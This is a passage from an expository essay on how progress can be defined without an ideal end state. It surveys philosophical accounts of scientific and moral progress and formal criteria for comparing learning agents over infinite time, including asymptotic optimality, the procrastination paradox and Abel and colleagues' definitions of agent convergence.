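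"Incoherent" seems too strong. We can tell health from its causes, even though harvests and wars affect it. Bird could also say what a direct connection is. To defend a claim about the Higgs boson, physicists have to rely on facts about how the magnets and detectors behaved, but not on facts about any peace treaty. This distinction will be blurred in places, but it separates Bakshi's own examples.

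Bakshi calls his positive account meliorism. He holds that a development is progress for a group of scientists, in a given context and act of inquiry, if and only if it improves the inquiry for them. He illustrates this with a runner training for a 26.2-mile marathon who runs 15 miles one week and 17 the next. She can say that she has cut the distance to her goal from 11.2 miles to 9.2, or simply that she ran two miles further than last week.

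Bakshi answers the objection that 17 miles is better than 15 only because the runner wants to reach 26.2. He says the norms of long-distance running already make running further better. Drawing on Jane Friedman's argument that inquiry, unlike chess, has no built-in end state, he suggests that the norms of asking and answering questions can supply a direction in science. The running example partly supports him. Up to 26.2 miles, measuring against the goal and comparing weeks show the same gain, because the goal cancels out when one week's shortfall is subtracted from another's, as the optimum does in a comparison of regrets. The two measures differ at 30 miles, where the runner has nothing left to gain against her goal but has improved again on earlier weeks.

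Meliorism fits everyday science well. An algorithm that predicts protein structures a thousand times faster is a bigger improvement than one that is twice as fast, and a technician who designs good wiring for an experiment contributes to progress in the same sense as Einstein. But the definition depends entirely on what counts as improving an inquiry. A large grant also improves an inquiry for the scientists who receive it, so the problem of the peace treaty comes back. Bakshi could say that the norms of inquiry exclude the grant and admit the algorithm, though neither answers a question by itself, but he would then need a distinction much like the one he does not allow Bird to make.

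### Closer to the truth

The main rival to all these views is that later theories are closer to the truth. In 1963, Karl Popper proposed a definition of closeness to the truth that was meant to work even for false theories. It compares theories by their consequences, the statements that follow from them. Theory B is closer to the truth than theory A if B keeps every true consequence of A, adds no false ones, and either gains a true consequence or loses a false one.

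In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory B can satisfy this definition, whatever A is. Since B is false, it has at least one false consequence, f.

1. Suppose B has a true consequence t that does not follow from A. Then "f and t" follows from B and is false. It does not follow from A, because t would then follow from A as well. So B has a false consequence that A lacks, which the definition forbids.
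2. Suppose instead that A has a false consequence g that does not follow from B. The statement "either f is false or g is true" follows from A, because g does, and it is true, because f is false. It does not follow from B, since B implies f, and the two together would give g. So A has a true consequence that B lacks, which the definition also forbids.

These are the only two ways B could be an improvement, so the definition never ranks one false theory above another. If a jar holds eight marbles, a guess of nine seems closer than a guess of twenty, but the definition does not rank it higher, because only the guess of twenty implies the true statement that there are not nine marbles.

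Later philosophers measured how closely a theory's picture of the world matches the real one. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of cold, dry and still weather gets nothing right, while a forecast of cold, rainy and windy weather gets two things out of three right. Miller showed that this ranking depends on the vocabulary, even when both vocabularies can describe exactly the same weather. Call weather "Minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is hot and windy or cold and still. The actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The first forecast becomes cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan, with one mistake, and the second becomes cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan, with three.

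Somebody has to choose which properties count as basic before measuring anything, much as somebody has to choose weights before averaging an agent's scores. This is true even though a defender can say that heat and rain are more basic properties than being Minnesotan, and most people would agree.

Like the piano tuner's ranking, ranking theories by their closeness to the truth depends on a target, in this case the whole truth, even if science never reaches it. Since nobody knows the whole truth, the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a compromise in which real progress means getting closer to the truth, and scientists estimate their progress from the evidence they already have.

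### Knowledge, understanding and goals

In *What Is Scientific Progress?* (2007), Bird argues that science progresses by accumulating knowledge, not just true beliefs. He imagines a community that reaches true beliefs by luck, using a method as bad as astrology, and abandons them when it sees how bad the method is. If progress were only a matter of having true beliefs, the community would progress while it trusted the method and regress when it recognized the flaw. Bird avoids this conclusion because true beliefs reached by luck are not knowledge. His account needs a fixed standard for what counts as knowledge, but since knowledge can accumulate without end, it does not need a state in which everything is known.

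In *Scientific Progress Without Justification*, Finnur Dellsén argues that Bird requires too much justification for progress. Scientists who know that most earlier theories in their field proved false may not be justified in believing the next one, and Bird would then have to say that such fields hardly ever progress. Dellsén instead thinks that science progresses when it enables people to understand more. Bakshi objects that the collider's machine-learning filters, which pick out promising collisions, are hard for anyone to understand. But a filter that nobody understands can still help physicists understand particles, so this objection again depends on rejecting the distinction between constituting progress and promoting it.

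Laudan later wrote, in *Science and Values* (1984), that progress makes sense only as progress toward a goal. He also held that a rational goal must be one people can reach and know they have reached, so he ruled out truth as a goal. This requirement looks too strict. People can sensibly try to be morally better without expecting to be perfect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, provided they can tell when they are improving. Laudan's claim that progress needs a goal fits his earlier account if "solve more problems" counts as a goal, and a goal of that kind gives a direction without an end point.

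Choi also defends the role of goals in progress. Melting chocolate and whipping egg whites are progress towards a cake, while freezing the chocolate and scrambling the eggs are not, and Choi thinks only the aim of baking a cake explains the difference. Dellsén (2025), in *Scientific Progress*, gives an opposing case in which your friend wants to ruin his health, but you hide his cigarettes and take him for walks. His health makes progress, contrary to his aim. Dellsén also imagines a science whose aim is to subordinate most of humanity to a supposedly superior few. Even if it achieved this aim completely, nobody should fund it as scientific progress.

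Choi accepts that achieving bad aims is not progress and defines progress as the achievement of good ones. Accidental discoveries are a difficulty for this definition. Alexander Fleming was not looking for the effect of penicillin when he noticed it in 1928, because mould had contaminated a dish of bacteria. If that was progress from the moment he noticed it, it was progress because the result was valuable. Progress therefore seems to require a standard of better and worse, but not an aim.

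| Account | What makes a later state better | Does it need a final state? |
|---|---|---|
| Popper | Its theories are closer to the whole truth | Yes, as a target, though science need not reach it |
| Bird | It contains more knowledge | No, only a fixed standard of knowledge |
| Dellsén | It enables people to understand more | No, only a fixed standard of understanding |
| Kuhn | It solves more puzzles, more precisely | No, only a fixed list of criteria |
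| Laudan | It has a higher balance of solved problems | No, only fixed weights |
| Kitcher | It relieves a present problem or limitation | No, and the standard can change at each step |
| Bakshi | It improves a particular inquiry | No, and the standard varies with the context |

### Moral progress as solving problems

The same ideas appeal to philosophers who want to say that abolishing slavery was progress without first describing a perfect society. Amanda Roth, in *Ethical Progress as Problem-Resolving* (2012), models moral progress on problem-solving in science and treats it as resolving moral problems. Rahel Jaeggi's *Critique of Forms of Life* focuses instead on the process by which societies deal with problems. She regards institutions such as the family or the market as responses to problems, and they run into crises when they can no longer cope. A society progresses if it learns from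 these crises, including why its earlier solutions failed, and regresses if something blocks this learning.

Michael Fuerstein objects that criteria of this kind bring in substantive values. A government that ends unrest by putting everyone under surveillance has solved a problem, at least as the government sees it. To deny that this is moral progress, we have to say that unrest was not the real problem, or that the surveillance creates a worse one for the people under it, and both answers rely on a view about freedom. Calling the surveillance a blockage to learning does not avoid this, because we still need to say whose experience a society ought to learn from.

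The objection succeeds against anyone who claims to define moral progress in neutral terms. But measuring progress still doesn't require an ideal society as the standard, because, as Sen argued, people can rank two arrangements without knowing the best possible one.

### Lost solutions

New theories often fail to solve some problems that their predecessors solved, which philosophers call Kuhn loss. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston. They thought that metals were made of various earths combined with phlogiston, and this shared ingredient explained why metals are much more alike than their ores. Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry explained why metals gain weight when they burn, but it had no phlogiston and so could not explain why metals are alike. Kuhn used the case to show that a successful revolution can reduce what a science explains.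 Physicists began to explain the similarity again only around 1900, with theories of electrons in metals.

If progress meant keeping every old solution and adding new ones, the chemical revolution would be neither progress nor regress. This definition is the same dominance criterion, applied to theories instead of agents. Laudan replies that gains can outweigh losses. In the earlier example, the new theory lost two solutions but still came out ahead if the old anomaly had a weight above 3. His reply is convincing for Lavoisier, whose chemistry went on to solve many problems, but it makes every such judgment depend on the weights.

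The weights also have to stay the same. If each generation revises them to favour the problems its own theories solve, every revolution can look like a gain even if science ends up back where it started. Laudan's rule gives some protection by counting a lost solution as an anomaly against the new theory, but only while scientists still regard the question as a problem.

### Who decides what counts as a problem

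Kuhn left the decision to the professional community and asked what better criterion there could be. But a community can improve its record by lowering its ambitions. *The Noetic Approach* (Dellsén 2022) describes the problem-solving account as one on which science can progress by solving problems or by eliminating or downgrading those that it perhaps cannot solve. A field with 20 unsolved problems that declares 15 of them outside its subject has only 5 left, without having discovered anything.

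A field is sometimes right to drop a question. Johannes Kepler tried to explain why there are exactly six planets, and astronomers were right to drop the question because there are not six and no law fixes the number. But dropping a question lowers the count of unsolved problems whether the question was bad or merely difficult.

In *Scientific Progress*, Rowbottom (2023) concludes that standards of progress are ultimately subjective. Dellsén replies that Rowbottom's reasons would make every value judgement subjective, including moral ones. He adds that when journals retract articles with invented data, the natural explanation is that science is better off without such data, and not merely by the standards of some group. This shows that judgements of scientific progress are no more subjective than other value judgements, but it does not settle whose standards to use when scientists disagree.

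Kitcher argued in 2001 that an inclusive discussion among ideal deliberators, representing the range of views in a society, should decide what science investigates. This would prevent a profession from choosing the questions by which its own progress is judged. The proposal does rely on an ideal, but it is an ideal way of deciding rather than a finished science.

Kuhn's postscript contains a more modest answer. Even when two camps speak partly different scientific languages, one can usually produce a few results that both can describe in the same words but only one can explain. Both sides can check, for example, a planet's position on a given night. A comparison that uses only such results does not depend on who won the revolution, although it will leave many changes unranked, especially early on.

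### Standards without ideals

The remaining worry is that a fixed standard amounts to an ideal. If solving problems is good, then solving all of them seems to be the perfect state.

If we measure a field's progress by how few unsolved problems it has, its best state is to have none, but if we measure it by how many problems it has solved, it has a best state only if problems run out. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports one reading of the philosopher Charles Peirce in which they do run out, because the number of scientific problems is finite, but it says there is no reason to expect truth to be accessible in that way. The two measures can also give opposite results. If a new theory raises the number of solved problems from 100 to 150 but uncovers enough new questions to raise the number of unsolved ones from 20 to 60, the field has improved by the count of solved problems and deteriorated by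 the count of unsolved ones. Kuhn's picture of science, in which a paradigm keeps supplying new puzzles, fits the count of solved problems better.

Even with an endless supply of problems, whether progress has a ceiling depends on how much each problem is worth. If each is worth half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the value of the first. If they are all worth the same, the total eventually passes any level.

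Kitcher and Bakshi avoid a fixed ideal more thoroughly, because they let the standard change with the circumstances, but they can't then infer long-term progress from a series of shorter-term improvements. Suppose chemistry in 1800 was better than in 1700 by the standards of 1800, and chemistry in 1900 was better than in 1800 by the standards of 1900. It doesn't follow that chemistry in 1900 was better than in 1700, because chemists in 1900 may have stopped caring about things that their predecessors did well. To compare the two directly, we have to apply one standard to both and defend it to people who would have chosen another.

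## Comparing agents by their long-run performance

Even with a fixed standard, it is hard to compare two agents that run forever. One may earn more reward this year and the other more in every later year. Comparing them means ranking two endless streams of rewards, and the usual methods give different results.

### Averages, discounts and running totals

The limit average is the average reward over the first k steps as k grows without bound. If that average never settles, Abel and colleagues use its lower limit, roughly the lowest level it keeps returning to. The discounted sum again weights a reward i steps away by γ^i.

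Economists who compare endless sequences of generations also use the overtaking criterion. One stream overtakes another if, from some step on, its running total is always higher. A looser version, called catching up, requires only that the total never be lower from some step on. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) cites 1965 papers by Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker for the overtaking criterion, and David Gale applied the idea to economic growth in 1967.

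The table applies these methods to four streams, with t as the number of the step and γ = 0.9.

| Rewards | Total after 100 steps | Total after 10,000 steps | Limit average | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, ... | 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, ... | 99 | 9,999 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 − 1/t | 94.8 | 9,990.2 | 1 | 7.4 |
| √t | 671.5 | 666,716.5 | Infinite | 28.6 |

The limit average gives the first three streams the same score. Compared with the first stream, the second loses only 1 in total, but the third loses 1/t at each step t. The third stream's total loss is 5.2 after 100 steps and 9.8 after 10,000, and it grows without bound, but so slowly that the average loss per step approaches zero.

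The discounted sum separates all four streams, but it depends mostly on their early rewards. An agent that earned 1 for 100 steps and 2 on every step after that would score 10.0003, barely more than an agent that always earned 1.

Overtaking also ranks all four, with √t first, then the stream of 1s, the stream with one 0, and 1 − 1/t. It gives the single 0 the same weight whenever it occurs. But it can rank agents differently from the discounted sum. An agent that earns 2 per step for ten steps and 0.9 per step after that has a discounted sum of 16.2, compared with 10 for the stream of 1s, yet its running total is lower at every step after the 110th.

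Overtaking does not rank every pair of agents. Suppose one agent's rewards repeat the pattern 1, 0, 0, 1 and another's repeat 0, 1, 1, 0. The first agent is 1 ahead after one step, level after two, 1 behind after three and level after four, and the cycle repeats. Because the lead keeps changing, neither agent meets the criterion for overtaking or catching up with the other. Both have a limit average of 0.5, and the discounted sum favours the first agent by 0.055 because its pattern starts with a 1.

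Overtaking also depends on the order of the steps. A stream that repeats 1, 1, 0 overtakes one that repeats 1, 0, even though each is a rearrangement of the other, since both contain infinitely many 1s and 0s. This is not a problem for an agent that takes its steps in a fixed order. But if the stream lists users whom an agent serves at the same time, listing them in a different order could change the ranking.

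No score can both rise whenever one step's reward rises and none falls, and stay the same whenever two steps swap rewards. The limit average lacks the first property, and the discounted sum lacks the second. *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (2025) attributes the proof of this impossibility to Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra in 2003. A ranking without scores can have both properties and still compare every pair of reward sequences, as Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980. The 2025 paper proves that ties in such a ranking can be vanishingly rare. But proving that a ranking exists doesn't give us a procedure for comparing two given agents.

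### Three definitions of endless improvement

To see whether an agent improves during its own life, we can compute its performance from each step onwards. The limit average cannot show this improvement, because it ignores any finite part of a stream. For example, the reward stream 1 − 1/t keeps rising, but its limit average is 1 from every step onwards. The discounted sum does rise with the rewards. If we use a discount factor of 0.9 and divide the sum by 10, so that earning 1 for ever is worth 1, the value of this stream starts at 0.74 and rises towards 1.

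An agent's asymptotic performance is the level its performance tends to. It is 1 both for an agent whose performance keeps rising toward 1 and for one that always earns 1, so it does not distinguish them, even though only the first improves. An agent that earns √t has no asymptotic performance, because its performance grows without bound.

There are at least three ways to define endless improvement directly, and the first two are the weak and strong readings of "no final level":

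1. Performance is higher at every step than at the one before.
2. Performance eventually passes every bound.
3. Performance rises at a rate that does not vanish. More exactly, there is a positive number c such that, from some step on, the average gain per step since the start is always above c.

| Performance at step t | Always rising | Past every bound | Rate does not vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/t | Yes | No | No |
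| √t | Yes | Yes | No |
| t | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, ... | No | Yes | Yes |

The average gain per step for √t is 0.09 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000, so it eventually falls below any c. The last row shows that an agent can improve without limit at a steady pace and still get worse at every second step. The first definition is therefore too strict for an agent that experiments, since most experiments lower its performance at first. It is also too lax, because 1 − 1/t satisfies it. If rewards are bounded, no agent can meet the second or third definition, even one that never stops learning.

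Whether an agent satisfies the third definition depends on how we measure its performance, so we have to choose a measure before we can call its progress steady or stalling. In the digit game of Arumugam and colleagues, a player who knows the first k entries of a hidden sequence earns a reward of 2^k a day. Suppose finding entry k takes 2^k days. After 10,000 days the player knows 12 entries and earns 4,096 a day. Her daily reward grows roughly in proportion to time, which satisfies the definition, but the number of entries she knows grows more and more slowly, which does not.

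### Approaching the optimum in the limit

Some theorists keep optimal performance as the standard but require agents only to approach it eventually. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares the agent's discounted reward from each step on with the most that any agent could obtain from the same position. It rescales both so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap shrinks to zero in every environment of a chosen class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of its gaps so far shrinks to zero. For example, an agent that makes a mistake at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and loses the same amount of reward each time, can meet the weak definition because it makes only 14 mistakes in its first 10,000 steps. It can't meet the strong one because it never stops making them.

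Lattimore and Hutter prove that if the discount weights are computable, no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic environment that a computer program could simulate. The proof for γ = 0.9 is as follows.

1. In the first environment, the action "up" always pays 0.5 and "down" always pays 0. Three downs in a row would lower the agent's value at the start of the run to 0.36 or less. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to get ever closer to 0.5, so after some step T it never again plays down three times in a row.
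2. The second environment is the same until T. After that, the third down in a row pays 1, and so does every later down.
3. The agent never makes that third move, so it receives the same rewards in both environments and acts the same way in both. In the second, its value is never above 0.5. Switching to down for good would cost it two rewards and then pay 1 for ever, which is worth 0.81. The gap therefore never falls below 0.31.

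The weak version is also hard to satisfy. No computable deterministic agent does so, because a program can simulate the agent and give a reward of 1 only for actions the agent does not choose. Under some discount functions, no agent is weakly optimal, computable or not. One example uses weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), which make the agent look further ahead as it ages. For ordinary discounting by γ^i, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent, but it is not computable. It acts as if it were in the first listed environment that fits its experience, and it explores in random bursts that grow longer but take up a shrinking share of its time.

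An agent can also get around the proof for the strong version by acting randomly. Suppose that, in either environment, it plays down at step t with probability 1/∛t, deciding afresh each time. This probability is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000, so the expected loss of reward from exploring shrinks to zero. The probability of three downs in a row starting at step t is about 1/t. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, the agent will, with probability 1, make such runs infinitely often and so find the hidden reward if there is one. The agent must not commit to a run in advance, because its value would then drop to 0.36 each time it began one.

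In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed an agent, Inq, that uses chance in this way in all computable environments, including random ones. Inq assigns a probability to each possible environment and updates these probabilities as it learns. The more it expects an experiment of any length to change the probabilities, the more likely it is to try it. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, Inq can gain only a finite amount of information, so its exploration falls towards zero. Inq is also an ideal, because its initial probabilities depend on the length of the shortest program for each environment, which no computer can work out in general.

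| | Lattimore and Hutter | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Deterministic | May randomise |
| Environments | Computable and deterministic | Computable, possibly random |
| Discounting | Any computable discount function | The agent must not look ever further ahead |
| The gap shrinks to zero | With certainty | With probability 1 |
| Strongly optimal agent | None exists | Inq |

The two results are compatible mainly because of the first row, but the choice of environments also matters. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that eventually acts optimally at every step if the class of environments is finite. The agent acts as if it were in the most rewarding environment that fits its experience. Whenever it receives less reward than expected, it rules out at least one environment, so this can happen only finitely many times.

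### Fatal experiments

Both definitions measure the gap from the agent's present position, so an agent can satisfy them by ruining its own prospects. Suppose a slot machine has an extra arm that jams it permanently. Once an agent pulls this arm, the most it could earn is zero, which is also what it does earn, so the gap is zero. That agent counts as asymptotically optimal, while one that keeps earning 0.55 a pull when it could earn 0.6 does not, because its gap never closes. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge the problem and think it is unavoidable for learning in environments with traps.

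*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try everything, assuming that it cannot get close to the maximum reward for ever (the No Heaven assumption). If the agent gave up on some course of action after finitely many attempts, there would be a computable environment that matched all its experience so far and in which one more attempt led to maximum reward for ever. In that environment, its gap would not shrink to zero.

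Something the agent tries may destroy it. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the probability of surviving 500 attempts is 0.7%, and the probability of surviving infinitely many is zero. The agent avoids destruction only if it stops encountering recognisable opportunities to destroy itself, in which case Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, even though this meant he might miss something valuable all his life.

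"Incapacitated" also describes an agent whose surroundings have become safe, so the condition is not necessarily as bad as it sounds. The theorem does not specify when the destruction would happen. But it shows that a cautious agent cannot be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and that this failure is no reason to criticise it.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate reasonable caution with an agent that can choose a safe action paying 0.5 or a gamble that pays 0 now but may start paying 1 at some unknown time. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the gamble never paying and 1/4 to it paying from the start. With γ = 0.9, trying the gamble once at the beginning has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the gamble fails at step 100, the probability that it will ever pay is only 1/103, so trying it again is no longer worth the lost reward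 and the agent stops. If the gamble then starts paying at step 200, the agent earns half of what it could from then on.

The paper proposes an agent, Mentee, whose performance is compared with a mentor's instead of the optimum. Mentee leaves exploration to the mentor, who could be a person, and defers less often as it learns. In the limit, it provably performs at least as well as the mentor. If the mentor avoids fatal experiments, Mentee doesn't need to make them, and it can still become better than the mentor. In a simple simulated environment with a trap and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to know the optimum, but it is weak if the mentor performs poorly.

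### A limit and the steps before it

A guarantee about the limit has no consequences for any particular finite time. An agent could act at random for a million steps, or any other finite number, then start running Inq from scratch, and it would still be strongly asymptotically optimal. No finite record of an agent's behaviour could show whether it has this property.

Overtaking has the same weakness. An agent that earns nothing for a million steps and 1.001 per step after that overtakes the stream of 1s, but only after about another billion steps. Anyone who will use the agent for less time than that is better off with the stream of 1s.

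A finite-time bound is more informative. If an agent's gap at step t is at most 1/t, for example, it is at most 0.01 by step 100. Lattimore and Hutter concede that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour, and they expect definitions that capture it to be harder to find.

### When it is always better to wait

If a later result is always better, an agent may put off using what it has gained. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever, and asked when we should drink it (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). Whichever day we choose, the next would have been better. But if we always wait another day, we never drink it, which is worse than drinking it on any day.

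The options can be ranked, with "never" at the bottom and each day above the one before, but following that ranking one step at a time causes trouble. Bartha, Barker and Hájek describe the general pattern in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*. Each choice in an infinite sequence looks like an improvement, but the whole sequence leads to a result far worse than the level its members were approaching. If the wine is worth 1 − 1/n on day n, its value approaches 1, but waiting for ever is worth 0.

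*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives an example in which Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices. Eve enjoys each slice she takes, but God will expel her from Eden if she takes infinitely many. No single slice can turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she is better off taking each slice. If she reasons this way about every slice, she takes infinitely many and God expels her.

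Arntzenius and colleagues answer that Eve can avoid this by binding herself in advance to a finite number of slices. If she cannot bind herself, they think the disaster does not count against the rule that guided her choices. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this excuse has surprising implications for other disputes in decision theory and that we should reject it. In the wine case, binding ensures that somebody drinks the wine, but it gives no reason to choose day 100 over day 101.

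Whether there is a good-enough day to drink the wine depends on how it improves. If its value on day n is 1 − 1/n, drinking it on day 100 gives up at most 0.01. If its value is √n, it grows without bound, so no day is close to the best. Discounting can make one day the best, but only if the discount eventually shrinks the value faster than waiting raises it. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value √n × 0.9^n is highest on day 5. If the wine instead doubled in value every day, waiting another day would always be better, even with the same discount.

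Agents that earn reward repeatedly can also use their gains while they improve. Suppose an agent can spend each day either practising, which raises its skill by 1, or working, which earns reward equal to its current skill. An agent that practises for n days and then works for ever earns n a day, and one that practises for n + 1 days eventually overtakes it. An agent that only practises earns nothing. But an agent that alternates between practice and work earns about t²/8 in t days, which eventually overtakes every plan with a fixed amount of practice. After 10,000 days it has earned about 12.5 million, compared with about 0.5 million for an agent that practised for 50 days and then only worked.

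### Agents that trust their successors

Eliezer Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox shows that an agent can put off a task forever even if it gains nothing by waiting. In the version in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), an agent wants someone to press a button at some time but doesn't care when. It can press the button now or leave the task to its successor, which runs the same program. It reasons that the successor will either press the button or have proved that someone will press it later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent doesn't press it now. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

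The agent's mistake is to trust its successor's proofs. If both use the same formal theory, this trust requires the theory to prove that whatever it proves is true, and therefore that it contains no contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. An agent that uses standard set theory lacks this trust, so it cannot justify waiting and therefore presses the button. But for the same reason, it cannot justify rewriting itself into an obviously safe new version that uses the same theory. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

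There are several partial solutions. An agent could accept only successors that use a weaker theory, but if it starts seven levels up, it can rewrite itself only seven times. Another solution permits any number of rewrites by using an infinite sequence of theories, each of which implies that the next proves only true statements within a restricted class. This class includes statements about every time ℓ, such as "for every time ℓ, the agent has not destroyed the world by ℓ". "The button gets pressed at some time" doesn't have this form, so an agent could not use the next theory's soundness on this class to justify waiting.

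Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem about unrestricted trust. If each theory in an infinite series proves that the next is sound, the theories can be true only of nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. In such a model, someone can press the button at a step that comes after every ordinary step, so the theories can be consistent even though no one ever presses the button in reality.

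Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the procrastination paradox. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses an oracle that can answer questions about agents that consult it. Each agent must press the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1, and otherwise may choose whether to press it. It is consistent for the oracle to give every agent a probability of 1 even though no agent ever presses the button.

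In the comments, one reader points out that the reasoning has no base case. If there were a last agent, it would have no successor to rely on and would press the button. Another reader doubts that agents in real life could keep leaving the button to their successors forever. The reply is that people see at once that they have to press the button now, so a theory that misses this does not capture how people reason.

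Discounting removes the paradox because the agent is no longer indifferent to delay. Even a 1% risk at each step that the button stops working would be enough, since pressing it at the next step would be worth at most 99% of pressing it now. If Pollock's wine doubled in value every day, however, the same risk would not lead the agent to drink it, because waiting one more day would still multiply its expected value by 1.98.

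## When a learning agent has converged

Researchers commonly say that a learning agent has converged when its learning curve levels off or its behaviour stops changing. Behaviour stops changing on the two-armed slot machine once the agent always pulls the same arm, and in a Markov decision process once the agent's choice in each state of the environment stays the same. This test doesn't work in environments described only by histories, because a history never repeats. Abel and colleagues therefore define convergence using the agent's own internal states, with one definition for behaviour and another for performance. A bounded agent has only finitely many internal states, so it must return to some of them.

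### The fewest states that reproduce the agent

The minimal size of an agent λ from step t is the smallest number of internal states with which another agent could reproduce everything λ does from then on. Let h be any history of at least t steps that λ can produce in the environment e, and let h′ be any possible continuation of h. Then

c_t(λ, e) = min {n : for every h there is an agent λₙ with n states such that λₙ(hh′) = λ(hh′) for every h′}.

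The limiting size c_∞(λ, e) is the limit of c_t(λ, e) as t grows. The agent's behaviour has converged when its minimal size can no longer decrease.

Suppose an agent pulls the left arm once and then the right arm once. If the right arm pays, the agent pulls it forever, and otherwise it pulls the left arm forever. The agent needs four states: "try left", "try right", "stay left" and "stay right". With only these states, it cannot remember whether the left arm paid.

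| Pulls completed | What the agent will do | Minimal size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Try both arms, then settle on one | 4 |
| 1 | Try the right arm, then settle on one | 3 |
| 2 or more | Pull the arm it has settled on | 1 |

The minimal size drops from 3 to 1 because the definition allows a different small agent for each history. After two pulls, the history shows which arm the agent has settled on, and one state is enough to keep pulling that arm. A single replacement that had to work after every history would need two states, one for each arm.

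Abel and colleagues prove that every bounded agent has a limiting size. As t grows, there are fewer histories to reproduce, so the minimal size never rises. It is a whole number no smaller than 1, so it can fall only finitely many times. In a bandit, an agent that settles on one arm, or on fixed probabilities for each arm, has a limiting size of 1. In a Markov decision process, an agent that settles on a fixed rule from observations to actions has a limiting size no larger than the number of possible observations.

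The theorem also means that the behaviour of every bounded agent converges, even if the agent never stops learning. Convergence in this sense means that the agent's future behaviour will not get any simpler to reproduce, though the agent may keep changing what it does. An agent that alternates between the two arms has a minimal size of 2 at every step, so its behaviour has converged before its first pull. An agent that keeps relearning a changing environment may need all its states forever, in which case its limiting size is its full size.

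### Returning to the same internal state

An agent's performance can vary just because its situation varies, so it would be too strict to require constant performance. Abel and colleagues compare performance only between visits to the same internal state. Let v(λ, e | h) be the agent's performance from the end of history h onwards. The distortion from step t is

δ_t(λ, e) = sup |v(λ, e | h) − v(λ, e | hh′)|,

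where the supremum covers all possible histories h of at least t steps and all continuations h′ that bring the agent back to the internal state it was in after h. The limiting distortion δ_∞(λ, e) is the limit as t grows, and performance has converged when the distortion reaches this limit.

This limit always exists too, because the distortion never rises and never falls below zero. But the distortion can approach its limit without reaching it, and Abel and colleagues suspect that this happens in some environments. For example, suppose performance is the next reward, and a machine gives a reward of 1 − 1/t on pull t whatever the agent does. An agent with one state then has a distortion of about 1/t from step t, which approaches zero but never equals it.

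The four-state agent has zero distortion from the start. It never returns to "try left" or "try right", and its expected reward per pull is always 0.4 in "stay left" and 0.6 in "stay right". Its performance changes in the first few pulls, but only when its internal state changes, which the definition allows. Abel and colleagues prove that, in any Markov decision process, an agent whose internal state always records the latest observation has zero distortion throughout, even though it may still have a great deal to learn.

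They also state that the limiting distortion is zero in a Markov decision process for any agent that settles on a fixed rule from observations to actions. This claim needs a further condition. For example, an agent with a single internal state might always move back and forth between two rooms, one where the next reward is 1 and another where it is −1. Its rule and internal state never change, but its next reward alternates between 1 and −1. If performance is the next reward, the distortion stays at 2 forever. The proof doesn't account for an agent acting the same way in two rooms and getting different results. The claim holds if the agent's state records which room it is in, or if performance is the average reward over an infinite run, which is zero from either room.

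### Settling on bad behaviour

Behaviour and performance can converge at different times. The four-state agent's performance converges at step 0 and its behaviour at step 2. Abel and colleagues also describe a case with the opposite order, in which an agent takes the same action at every step and the environment's reward changes from 0 to 1 at step 10. The agent's behaviour has converged from the start, but if performance is defined as the next reward, the distortion in performance stays at 1 until step 10. The agent does not change at that step, so convergence in performance depends partly on the environment.

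Unlike asymptotic optimality, the two definitions don't depend on an optimum, so they apply even where no best performance exists. For the same reason, an agent can converge on bad behaviour. The four-state agent tries the right arm only once, and in 40% of runs that trial gives no reward and the agent ends up on the worse arm. Its limiting size is 1 and its limiting distortion is 0 whichever arm it ends up on, and an agent that has always pulled the left arm has the same values.

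A falling minimal size does not show that an agent is improving, either. If an agent discards everything it has learned and chooses arms by tossing a coin from then on, its minimal size also drops to 1.

### Agents that never stop searching

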